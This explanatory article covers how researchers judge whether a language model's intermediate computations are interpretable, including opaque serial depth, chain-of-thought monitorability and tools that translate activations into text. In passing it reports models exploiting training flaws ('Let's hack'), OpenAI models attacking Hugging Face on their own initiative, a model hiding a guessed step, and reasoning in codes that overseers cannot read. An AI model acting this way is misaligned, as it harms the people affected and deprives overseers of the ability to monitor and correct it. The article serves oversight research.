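# Deciding which intermediate computations of an AI model count as interpretable

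## What has to be decided, and what depends on it

A large language model turns text into more text through a very long calculation. Some of the intermediate values are words, but most are lists of numbers that people cannot read without help. An intermediate value counts as *interpretable* if a person can understand it, either directly or after a translation into text, and as *opaque* if not. Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human oversight require people to classify every relevant value as one or the other. There is no formal test for this, so people have to use their judgment, and the result can depend heavily on how they do so.

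### One step of a language model

Researchers often draw such a calculation as a *computation graph*, a diagram in which each *node* is a value and each edge shows that one value is used to compute another. One example is Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) lists its dimensions. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 262,144. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 1,152 numbers, called an embedding, and these vectors then go through 26 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into the vector at each position, and a small network transforms the result. The vectors the model computes along the way are its *activations*.

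At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, $h_t$, by a matrix $W$ and turns the resulting scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

A sampling program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The choice of one token out of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while the network computes the distribution from a top vector of 1,152 numbers. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) describes the feedback channel in a standard model as narrow because the model discards this vector and returns only the sampled token to the bottom of the stack, and it proposes to change this.

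Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Its tokens are nodes in the graph like any others, except that a person can read them.

### Why long reasoning has to surface in writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, bases an argument about oversight on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It points out that information can get from a later layer to an earlier one only through the written token.

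One can check this by following the edges. Inside the network, they lead from each layer to the next. Attention edges also lead from earlier positions to later ones, but they too end at a higher layer than they began. A path through Gemma 3 1B that avoids written tokens can therefore cover at most 26 layers. If the model writes a thousand tokens, the longest path through the whole computation may cover some 26,000 layers, but it has to pass through a token at least once every 26. Attention does give each new position access to stored activations from earlier ones, so the token is far from the only link between steps. These other links make more information available at each step, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, because every move to a later position also moves up a layer.

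The written tokens are thus a bottleneck for long serial reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues compare them to working memory. A theorem supports this comparison. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if they answer immediately, can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that logic circuits of moderate size can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. With $T$ steps of chain of thought, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that resist parallel computation, such as repeated squaring, especially for shallow models. The theorem concerns what a network of a given shape could compute and does not establish what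 a trained model actually puts into its tokens.

The wiring also doesn't determine whether people can understand the tokens. A model could use English words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues rely here on a *natural language prior*: a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human text tends to use words as people use them. They combine this prior with the argument from wiring into what they call the externalized reasoning property, which holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. The property ensures that some of the reasoning appears in the text. They caution that the incriminating part might still happen in the activations, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning.

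Even so, this was useful to overseers. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, and models caught exploiting flaws in their training have written things as plain as "Let's hack". Chains of thought also help with investigating incidents afterwards. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026).

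### Opaque serial depth

Korbak and colleagues' bottleneck argument distinguishes designs that force a model to reason visibly from designs that do not, but it does not quantify the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure it with *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step.

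To find a model's opaque serial depth, one first joins all the runs of the network that go into an answer into a single large circuit, connecting the outputs of each run to the inputs of the runs that use them. One then marks the interpretable nodes, including the overall input and output. Each marked node after the input is the result of a computation that starts from other marked nodes, with nothing marked in between. The depth of each such computation is its *circuit depth*, the number of elementary steps on the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose circuit depth over a count of layers because nobody agrees on what a layer is, and because circuit depth measures the serial part of a computation while allowing any amount of parallel work. Finding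 the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds.

The definition is mathematical except for one input, the set of nodes marked as interpretable, which whoever uses the definition has to supply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "there is not yet a precise technical definition of interpretability" with which to make this choice, and they expect it to involve significant judgement calls.

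These decisions can greatly change a model's measured depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, is 1.1 times that of its ordinary counterpart if the values it passes between steps count as interpretable, and 28.6 times if they don't. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, present evidence that these values are mostly readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) agree about how the model is wired but classify the same values as opaque.

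### The designs in question

For a standard transformer with ordinary training, it is fairly uncontroversial to count tokens as interpretable and activations as not. Other designs make this classification harder to defend because they change what passes between steps or the pressures that shape the text.

A *reasoning model* has the same graph as a standard transformer, but it is trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching correct final answers. Korbak and colleagues observe that this treats the chain of thought much like an activation, since nobody supervises it directly and it changes in whatever way leads to more reward. Enough training of this kind may therefore change whether a node counts as interpretable, even though the graph stays the same.

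A *text diffusion model* drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it repeatedly. DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and typically revises it 12 to 16 times, or up to 48 times in the worst case that Engels and colleagues consider. Each round passes the next one the current tokens and a *self-conditioning vector* for each position. This vector is an average of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token. Anyone can read the tokens, but they are not a bottleneck, because information also flows through the vectors.

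A model that uses a *continuous chain of thought* does part of its reasoning without writing tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the final vector $h_t$ directly back into the model as the next input. The model repeats this for as many steps as the designers allow, then returns to words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such vectors are interpretable. If they are not, every extra step adds the depth of another full pass through the network to the uninterpretable computation.

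Some newer designs keep the token and pass a vector along with it. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* blends the previous top vector into the embedding of the token just sampled. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also gives the lower parts of the network access to deeper computation from the preceding token, which standard attention does not. Such a model still produces an ordinary-looking chain of thought, but its reasoning no longer has to pass through that text.

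A *looped transformer* runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with eight layers: two that process the input, four that repeat, and two that produce the output. With 32 repetitions, it behaves like a 132-layer network. The tokens are still a bottleneck, but the opaque stretch between them is longer. They stop being a bottleneck in a variant that shares stored activations between different depths of the loop. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that this variant's opaque depth would grow with every token written.

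Finally, a model may have a *stored opaque memory*, in which it saves activations and retrieves them in later sessions. It can retrieve an entry, process it further and save it again, so the size of the network does not limit how much hidden computation can go into a single entry. Memories saved as readable notes do not raise this problem.

### Who needs the answer

There are commercial reasons to build looped and full-bandwidth transformers. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Full-bandwidth transformers match or approach the performance of standard ones trained on about one and a half times as much text.

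In September 2026 the issue arose for OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, one of the most capable models in the world. Following a report in *The Information*, Kahn wrote that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, the company appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as adding that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is in effect a claim about opaque serial depth, and its meaning is definite only if we know at which nodes the counting starts and stops. Presumably Pachocki counted from one written token to the next.

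How hard a model is to monitor also depends on more than depth. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, though they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

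Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Kahn's article, calls for AI companies to publish externally verified figures for the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models near the frontier, including internal prototypes. It suggests that a significant rise might trigger an outside review. Under such a scheme, a company that marks too many nodes as interpretable would report a reassuringly low number for a model that can do a great deal of hidden reasoning. Marking too few would count against efficient designs whose inner workings people could in fact follow.

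### The order of the judgement

Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss several kinds of evidence for deciding whether a node is interpretable. It makes sense to consider them in an order that lets each step rely on the one before. For instance, a vector has to be put into words before anyone can question it, and answers based on a false translation would be better evidence about the translator than about the node.

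1. Translate the contents of the node into text, unless they are text already.
2. Read the result. It should be coherent, and it should cover the reasoning one would expect to find at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as no more than a sanity check.
3. Check the translation against the node, because a fluent description can include claims that the vector does not support.
4. Use the node to answer questions about the model's computation or behaviour for which the right answer is known independently.
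5. Intervene. If a paraphrase with the same meaning replaces the original contents, or if only a few readable tokens are let through, a model that relied on the readable meaning should do about as well as before.
6. Examine the training, and in particular whether it pushed the node towards human language or towards something else. This requires no access to the contents and is possible even before the model exists, which is why Sheffield and colleagues base their whole rule on the architecture and the training recipe.

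## Turning a node's contents into text

A person can understand a node only if its contents are in a form they can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only translations into ordinary text. For the tokens a model emits, the translation is the identity function, which changes nothing, because each token already stands for a fixed string of characters. Activations are harder to translate because a single number in an activation seldom has a meaning of its own.

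The simplest tools for translating activations into text multiply the vector by a matrix that the model already contains, and the most elaborate are themselves language models. A language model can express far more than a matrix can, but it also has extensive general knowledge, so it is harder to tell which parts of a description came from the vector and which came from the translator.

### Reading an activation with the model's own vocabulary

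The *logit lens*, a method from 2020, borrows the last step of the model's own calculation. Each layer $\ell$ of a transformer adds something to the vector it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

After the top layer, the model normalises the result, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and applies the output matrix $W$. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and takes this last step early:

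$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that this amounts to setting to zero everything the later layers would have added. The output is a ranking of the vocabulary, roughly the model's guess at the next token if it stopped at that layer.

In an invented example, a model has vectors of three numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Partway through processing "She poured the tea into her", its normalised vector at the last position is (2, 1, −1). Each token has its own row in $W$, and its score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of that row and the vector.

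| Token | Row of $W$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 | 65% |
| mug | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 24% |
| pot | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 9% |
| the | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2% |
| seven | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0.3% |

A researcher would report the top three tokens, "cup", "mug" and "pot", and conclude that the vector at this layer already represents something that holds tea.

The logit lens needs no training and takes little enough compute to apply at every layer and position. It works best on vectors that already resemble those at the final layer. In GPT-2, the rankings from successive layers converge fairly steadily on the final answer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, however, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible output from it before layer 21. They suggest that the later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and that a model may represent the same feature differently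 at different depths.

Their *tuned lens* corrects for both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

To fit them, Belrose and colleagues run the model on ordinary text and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This requires no labels and leaves the model unchanged. Keeping the model's own $W$ also means fitting far fewer parameters. With Gemma 3 1B's dimensions, each $A_\ell$ would have about 1.3 million entries, while a new output matrix for each layer would have about 300 million. Because the target is the model's own prediction, not the true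 next word, fitting doesn't push the lens to learn things that the model hasn't.

Both lenses describe an activation only by how it affects the next token. If the vector after "into her" also encodes that the tea is poisoned, the ranking will not show this unless it changes which word is likely to follow. The ranking also consists of isolated words. No single token means "planning to mislead the grader", so someone who finds "trick" and "fake" near the top has to guess the full idea.

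Some of the disputed nodes are natural candidates for the logit lens. A continuous thought in Coconut is a top-layer vector, which is what the output matrix normally works on, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people might still be able to use the logit lens to understand such thoughts as tokens. Engels and colleagues applied it to DiffusionGemma. But when a model feeds its vectors back to itself, the architecture doesn't require them to stay close to any particular word.

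### Having a model describe the vector

One can also give the vector to a language model and have it describe the contents in whole sentences. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method for this. A researcher runs the model on the original text and saves the activation of interest, then runs the same model, or a different one, on a separate prompt that contains a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation and lets the model continue writing, with that vector as its only access to the original text.

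The second prompt determines what kind of description the model produces. If the prompt is "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in place of X, the model describes whatever the activation seems to refer to. Another prompt lists random words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with the placeholder, so that the model continues the pattern with a single token. The logit lens is a special case of this method in which the researcher inserts the activation at the last layer.

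In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers of a model and had the model describe each one. The early descriptions were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after that. The logit lens mostly fails at such early layers.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed much the same idea at about the same time. Their prompt has five placeholder tokens in place of a user's message, followed by the opening words of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. They overwrite the placeholders at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and let the model finish the reply.

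Neither method involves any training. Their main weakness is that the model keeps computing after the researcher has inserted the vector. If "The capital of X is" yields "Paris", the vector may have encoded Paris, or it may have encoded only France, with the later layers supplying the capital. Chen and colleagues discuss the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the vector might hold no more than the name of the mountain. They therefore score each word $t_i$ of a description by how much the vector $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt and the words before it:

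$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

A word scores close to zero if the preceding words already make it likely, even when the vector encodes it. A high score is therefore evidence that the vector encodes the word, but a low score doesn't rule this out.

The vector is also mismatched with the layer it is inserted into. Lower layers never receive vectors from deep in the stack in normal operation, so there is no particular reason they should handle them well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as an inherent problem of patching and presents fine-tuning as the remedy.

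### Training on questions with known answers

Fine-tuning a verbalizer requires activations with known contents. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces them by giving the target model, the one under study, a known instruction. A language model writes this instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with a question about the assistant ("What is the assistant's tone?") and the right answer. The target model then processes a conversation under the instruction while the researchers save its activations. They train the verbalizer to answer the question correctly from these activations, without access to the conversation.

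In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much broader range of training tasks. The prompt of an activation oracle contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation and a question in ordinary English. After the second layer of the oracle, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

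$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Besides the LatentQA questions, the training data include yes-or-no questions based on seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. In another task, the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can be used for this task because it already contains the answer. The full set has about a million examples, with activations taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. Training takes little compute by current standards, and 90 GPU-hours were enough for a model with 70 billion parameters.

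An activation oracle suits a node when someone has a specific question about it. It can read many positions at once, though only one layer per prompt, and its answers can be longer than a single token. Those answers cover only what someone asks about. The correct answers used in training all came from text the researchers had, so how well the oracle works on contents that aren't written down anywhere depends on how well its training generalises.

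Most verbalizers start out as copies of the target model, so studying a large model takes a lot of compute. Two methods let one verbalizer serve several models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a shared decoder, with a small adapter for each model and layer that converts an activation into a series of vectors the decoder accepts in place of word embeddings. With a 4-billion-parameter decoder and a 12-billion-parameter target, the two stages of training took 2.7 and 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 7.1 and 26.5 when the target served as its own decoder. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its verbalizer describes these directions one at a time, and a learned linear map extends it to other models.

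### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that does not use known answers. A description counts as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both derived from the target model.

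The *verbalizer* is a full copy of the target with a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of a token at a marked place in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a constant vector then convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

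If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the estimate, training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1 beforehand. They report results as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

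$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a description that gave no improvement over guessing the average would score 0.

If the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never encountered a deep-layer activation in the place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, a round of ordinary supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and save the target's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a short analysis of each shortened passage. For example, one passage on Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and the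 analysis notes that the name of the dynasty needs completing. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage the FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main stage, both models train together. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations from the target as it processes ordinary text.
2. Let the verbalizer write descriptions of each activation. In the openly released version, it writes a group of alternatives for each one.
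3. Let the reconstructor rebuild the activation from every description, and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by standard regression, so that its estimates for these descriptions come closer to the originals.
5. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as the reward, so that descriptions with a smaller error become more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce the error the way numbers can. Reinforcement learning instead makes successful descriptions more probable.

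Minimizing the squared error doesn't require readable English, so the two models could learn to reconstruct well using a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start is one safeguard against this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another, a penalty based on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and the ones it had just after the warm start. Training balances the reward against this penalty, which grows as the verbalizer drifts from its starting style.

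For the three Claude models in the paper, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs raised it from 0.38 to 0.71. As Šekrst and Geld stress, these numbers compare vectors. They do not measure how many of a description's claims are true.

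The style of the descriptions also calls for some caution, because the warm-start prompt asked Claude which features a language model would be attending to at the point where the text breaks off, rather than asking for a plain summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. When an NLA's output reads like the inner monologue of a model predicting text, some of that style presumably comes from what Claude made up rather than from the activation.

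An advantage of an NLA over an activation oracle is that the user doesn't need to know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had been mentioning Russian since well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have revealed this. They also argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer, because an oracle asked about Russian could guess from the question.

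### What a description leaves out

A standard NLA works on one layer at a time. The Claude versions mostly use activations from about two thirds of the way up, so they miss information that the model holds only at other depths. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, saw this problem in small models that had learned to keep a secret word. For six of the words, their NLA was more likely to reveal the secret from an early-layer activation than from a layer 24 activation, even though they had trained it on layer 24.

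Their remedy is to give the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers, plus one vector that pools information from earlier positions in the text using learned attention weights. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation, since adding layers to its task brought no benefit. The verbalizer can therefore draw on the other layers and positions, but training rewards it for describing them only to the extent that this helps rebuild the layer-24 activation.

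An NLA also describes only one position at a time. Treating a whole layer of a standard transformer as an interpretable bottleneck, where the count of opaque steps restarts, would require translating that layer's activations at every position, because attention also draws on earlier positions. At up to 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript could require five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their method impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that describes the average of up to 256 consecutive activations. This requires far fewer descriptions, but averaging dilutes anything present at only one position.

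According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model, with little loss in FVE. Other kinds of vectors, such as continuous thoughts or the entries of an opaque memory, would presumably need their own NLA. In principle one could be trained, because the main stage of training requires only a supply of vectors to describe and rebuild.

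The text leaves out part of the activation. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20% to 40% of the variance is missing from the rebuilt vector. The missing part could be noise or content that is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden backdoor, which may be unable to verbalise the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The model's later layers use the whole vector, including whatever the description leaves out.

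## Reading the text for coherence, and what that cannot show

Once the contents of a node are in words, the easiest check is to read them and see whether they are coherent and contain the reasoning one would expect. Researchers have developed this check most fully for chains of thought.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turns the check into two scores, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures how well the person who set the task could follow the text unaided, in the language of the task. *Coverage* measures how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains. The text gets full marks for coverage if that person could use it to reach the same answer without adding any non-trivial step.

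A language model assigns the scores. Its prompt contains the definitions, a description of each score level and some rated examples. In each example, a model has to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and it answers 5.

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and does the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| The same solution in German, to a question in English | 0 | 4 |
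| Only states that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Sees the right numbers in the shapes of clouds | 2 | 2 |
| Correct solution, then a false "correction" to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks on both scores because neither measures whether the reasoning is good or agrees with the answer. A monitor needs the text to contain the reasoning behind the answer somewhere, and this row's text does.

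Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard tasks. On an easy task the model may not need to write anything down, so its text could be a rationalisation after the fact. If the model fails a task, a muddled text may only show that the model was confused. To test the scoring, they damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility.

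They then scored five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater:

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar scores, the lowest being 93.6% for Qwen3 235B's legibility. Most lapses were in coverage. GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning never mentioned, and Qwen3 235B sometimes appeared to guess a crucial step and hide the guess.

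How complete a text is depends on who reads it. Emmons and colleagues define coverage for a human reader but use a strong language model to rate it, and they acknowledge that the rater's abilities implicitly determine which steps a text may skip. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested weaker readers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave two small language models progressively longer opening portions of a reasoning text and recorded how often the models then solved the problem. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models they studied, but its texts ranked 11th by this measure. Because the measure averages over all the portions, a complete text also scores lower if it gets to the point late. Even so, the result suggests that a text with 96.7% coverage for one reader may have considerably less for another.

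### Why fluent text is weak evidence

These scores are useful for noticing when a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider them unsuitable for certifying that a node is interpretable, because interpretability depends on how the text relates to the node, while coherence is a property of the text alone. Suppose a verbalizer describes a thousand activations and someone shuffles the descriptions. Each description is as coherent as before, so a rater would give it the same legibility score, even though almost all of them are now attached to the wrong activation.

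A rater judges coverage by comparing the description with the task and the answer, without looking at the node. Coverage is harder to fake, since a rater would notice if the description of a chemistry problem were paired with a geometry question. But if a verbalizer can detect from a vector that the model is working on a geometry problem, it can write out the textbook solution even if the model is solving the problem in some other way.

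Verbalizers are also trained to be fluent. The warm start of a natural language autoencoder trains it to write plausible analyses, and the penalty for drifting from that style keeps it writing them, whatever the vector contains. Sheffield and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a small model turns arbitrary bits into ordinary sentences and back, and a reasoning model passes its activations through this converter every few layers. The text in between would be readable, but its meaning would be unrelated to what the model was computing. Real verbalizers do confabulate, and researchers have measured how often.

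An invented example shows how little a fluent description can be worth. Suppose a verbalizer produces coherent text for 99% of interpretable nodes and for 95% of opaque ones, and that before reading anything we give a node a 50% chance of being interpretable. After reading a coherent description, the chance is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51$$

Reading more descriptions by the same verbalizer may not help much, because the same training made them all fluent. Incoherent text would be much more informative. It appears for 1% of interpretable nodes and 5% of opaque ones, so seeing it would lower the chance that a node is interpretable from 50% to about 17%. Coherent text is very little evidence that a node is interpretable.

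A chain of thought has no separate translator that could make it fluent. If a model that slipped into a private code produced garbled text 40% of the time, coherent text would raise the probability that the model had not slipped from the same 50% to about 62%. This is better evidence than a coherent translation, but it is still weak because a language model's own training also makes it fluent.

Even when every sentence is clear, readers can be wrong about how the model uses it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from reasoning texts and had the model rewrite a later sentence, to see whether the later sentence's meaning changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences changed that meaning when deleted. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The texts were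 about school mathematics, which the models find easy, so the written steps may not have mattered much to the answer. In one question, the influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer instead. After each step of a solution, they let the model finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and the chance of reaching its original answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two steps look equally important on the page. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did poorly. The best of them reached only a ninth of the highest score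 possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training brought judges to roughly half of the achievable score on wrong solutions, but only to 10–20% of it on correct ones. These results are for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, similarly argue that chains of thought in general are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

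### When the text is garbled

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a node because its text reads badly. The German solution to the triangle problem scores 0 for legibility, although anyone who knows German can follow it. Emmons and colleagues defend this score by arguing that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. That makes sense for monitoring, but the German text is as interpretable as the English one.

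*The unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". It also discusses GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model. In tests by the evaluation group Apollo, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, so a reader could recover the meaning by translating them. But they were also more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops.

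Odd wording should count against a node only if the model relies on content that readers cannot recover. People can learn to read shorthand, and filler that the model doesn't use contains nothing they need to understand.

These cases can be hard to tell apart, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. The researcher Jozdien found that R1 often wrote gibberish when answering graduate-level science questions. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with R1 running on a different company's servers. The same language model graded both sets of texts for illegibility.

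| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

So the gibberish came largely from how the first host ran the model. It was also not a superior private language, since 42 of the 60 most garbled texts led to wrong answers. On the questions where the original texts were worst, the error rate was 78% on the first host and 48% on the second.

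Jozdien accepted that a faulty setup had contaminated the results, and added that the grader had sometimes marked down text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another post on the same forum, also reports trouble reproducing garbled reasoning in open models and describes limitations of using language models to detect it. Jozdien still argued that garbled reasoning might be worse than clear reasoning but better than none, in which case the model would be benefiting from text that overseers cannot read. Nostalgebraist agreed that the new experiment had not tested this possibility.

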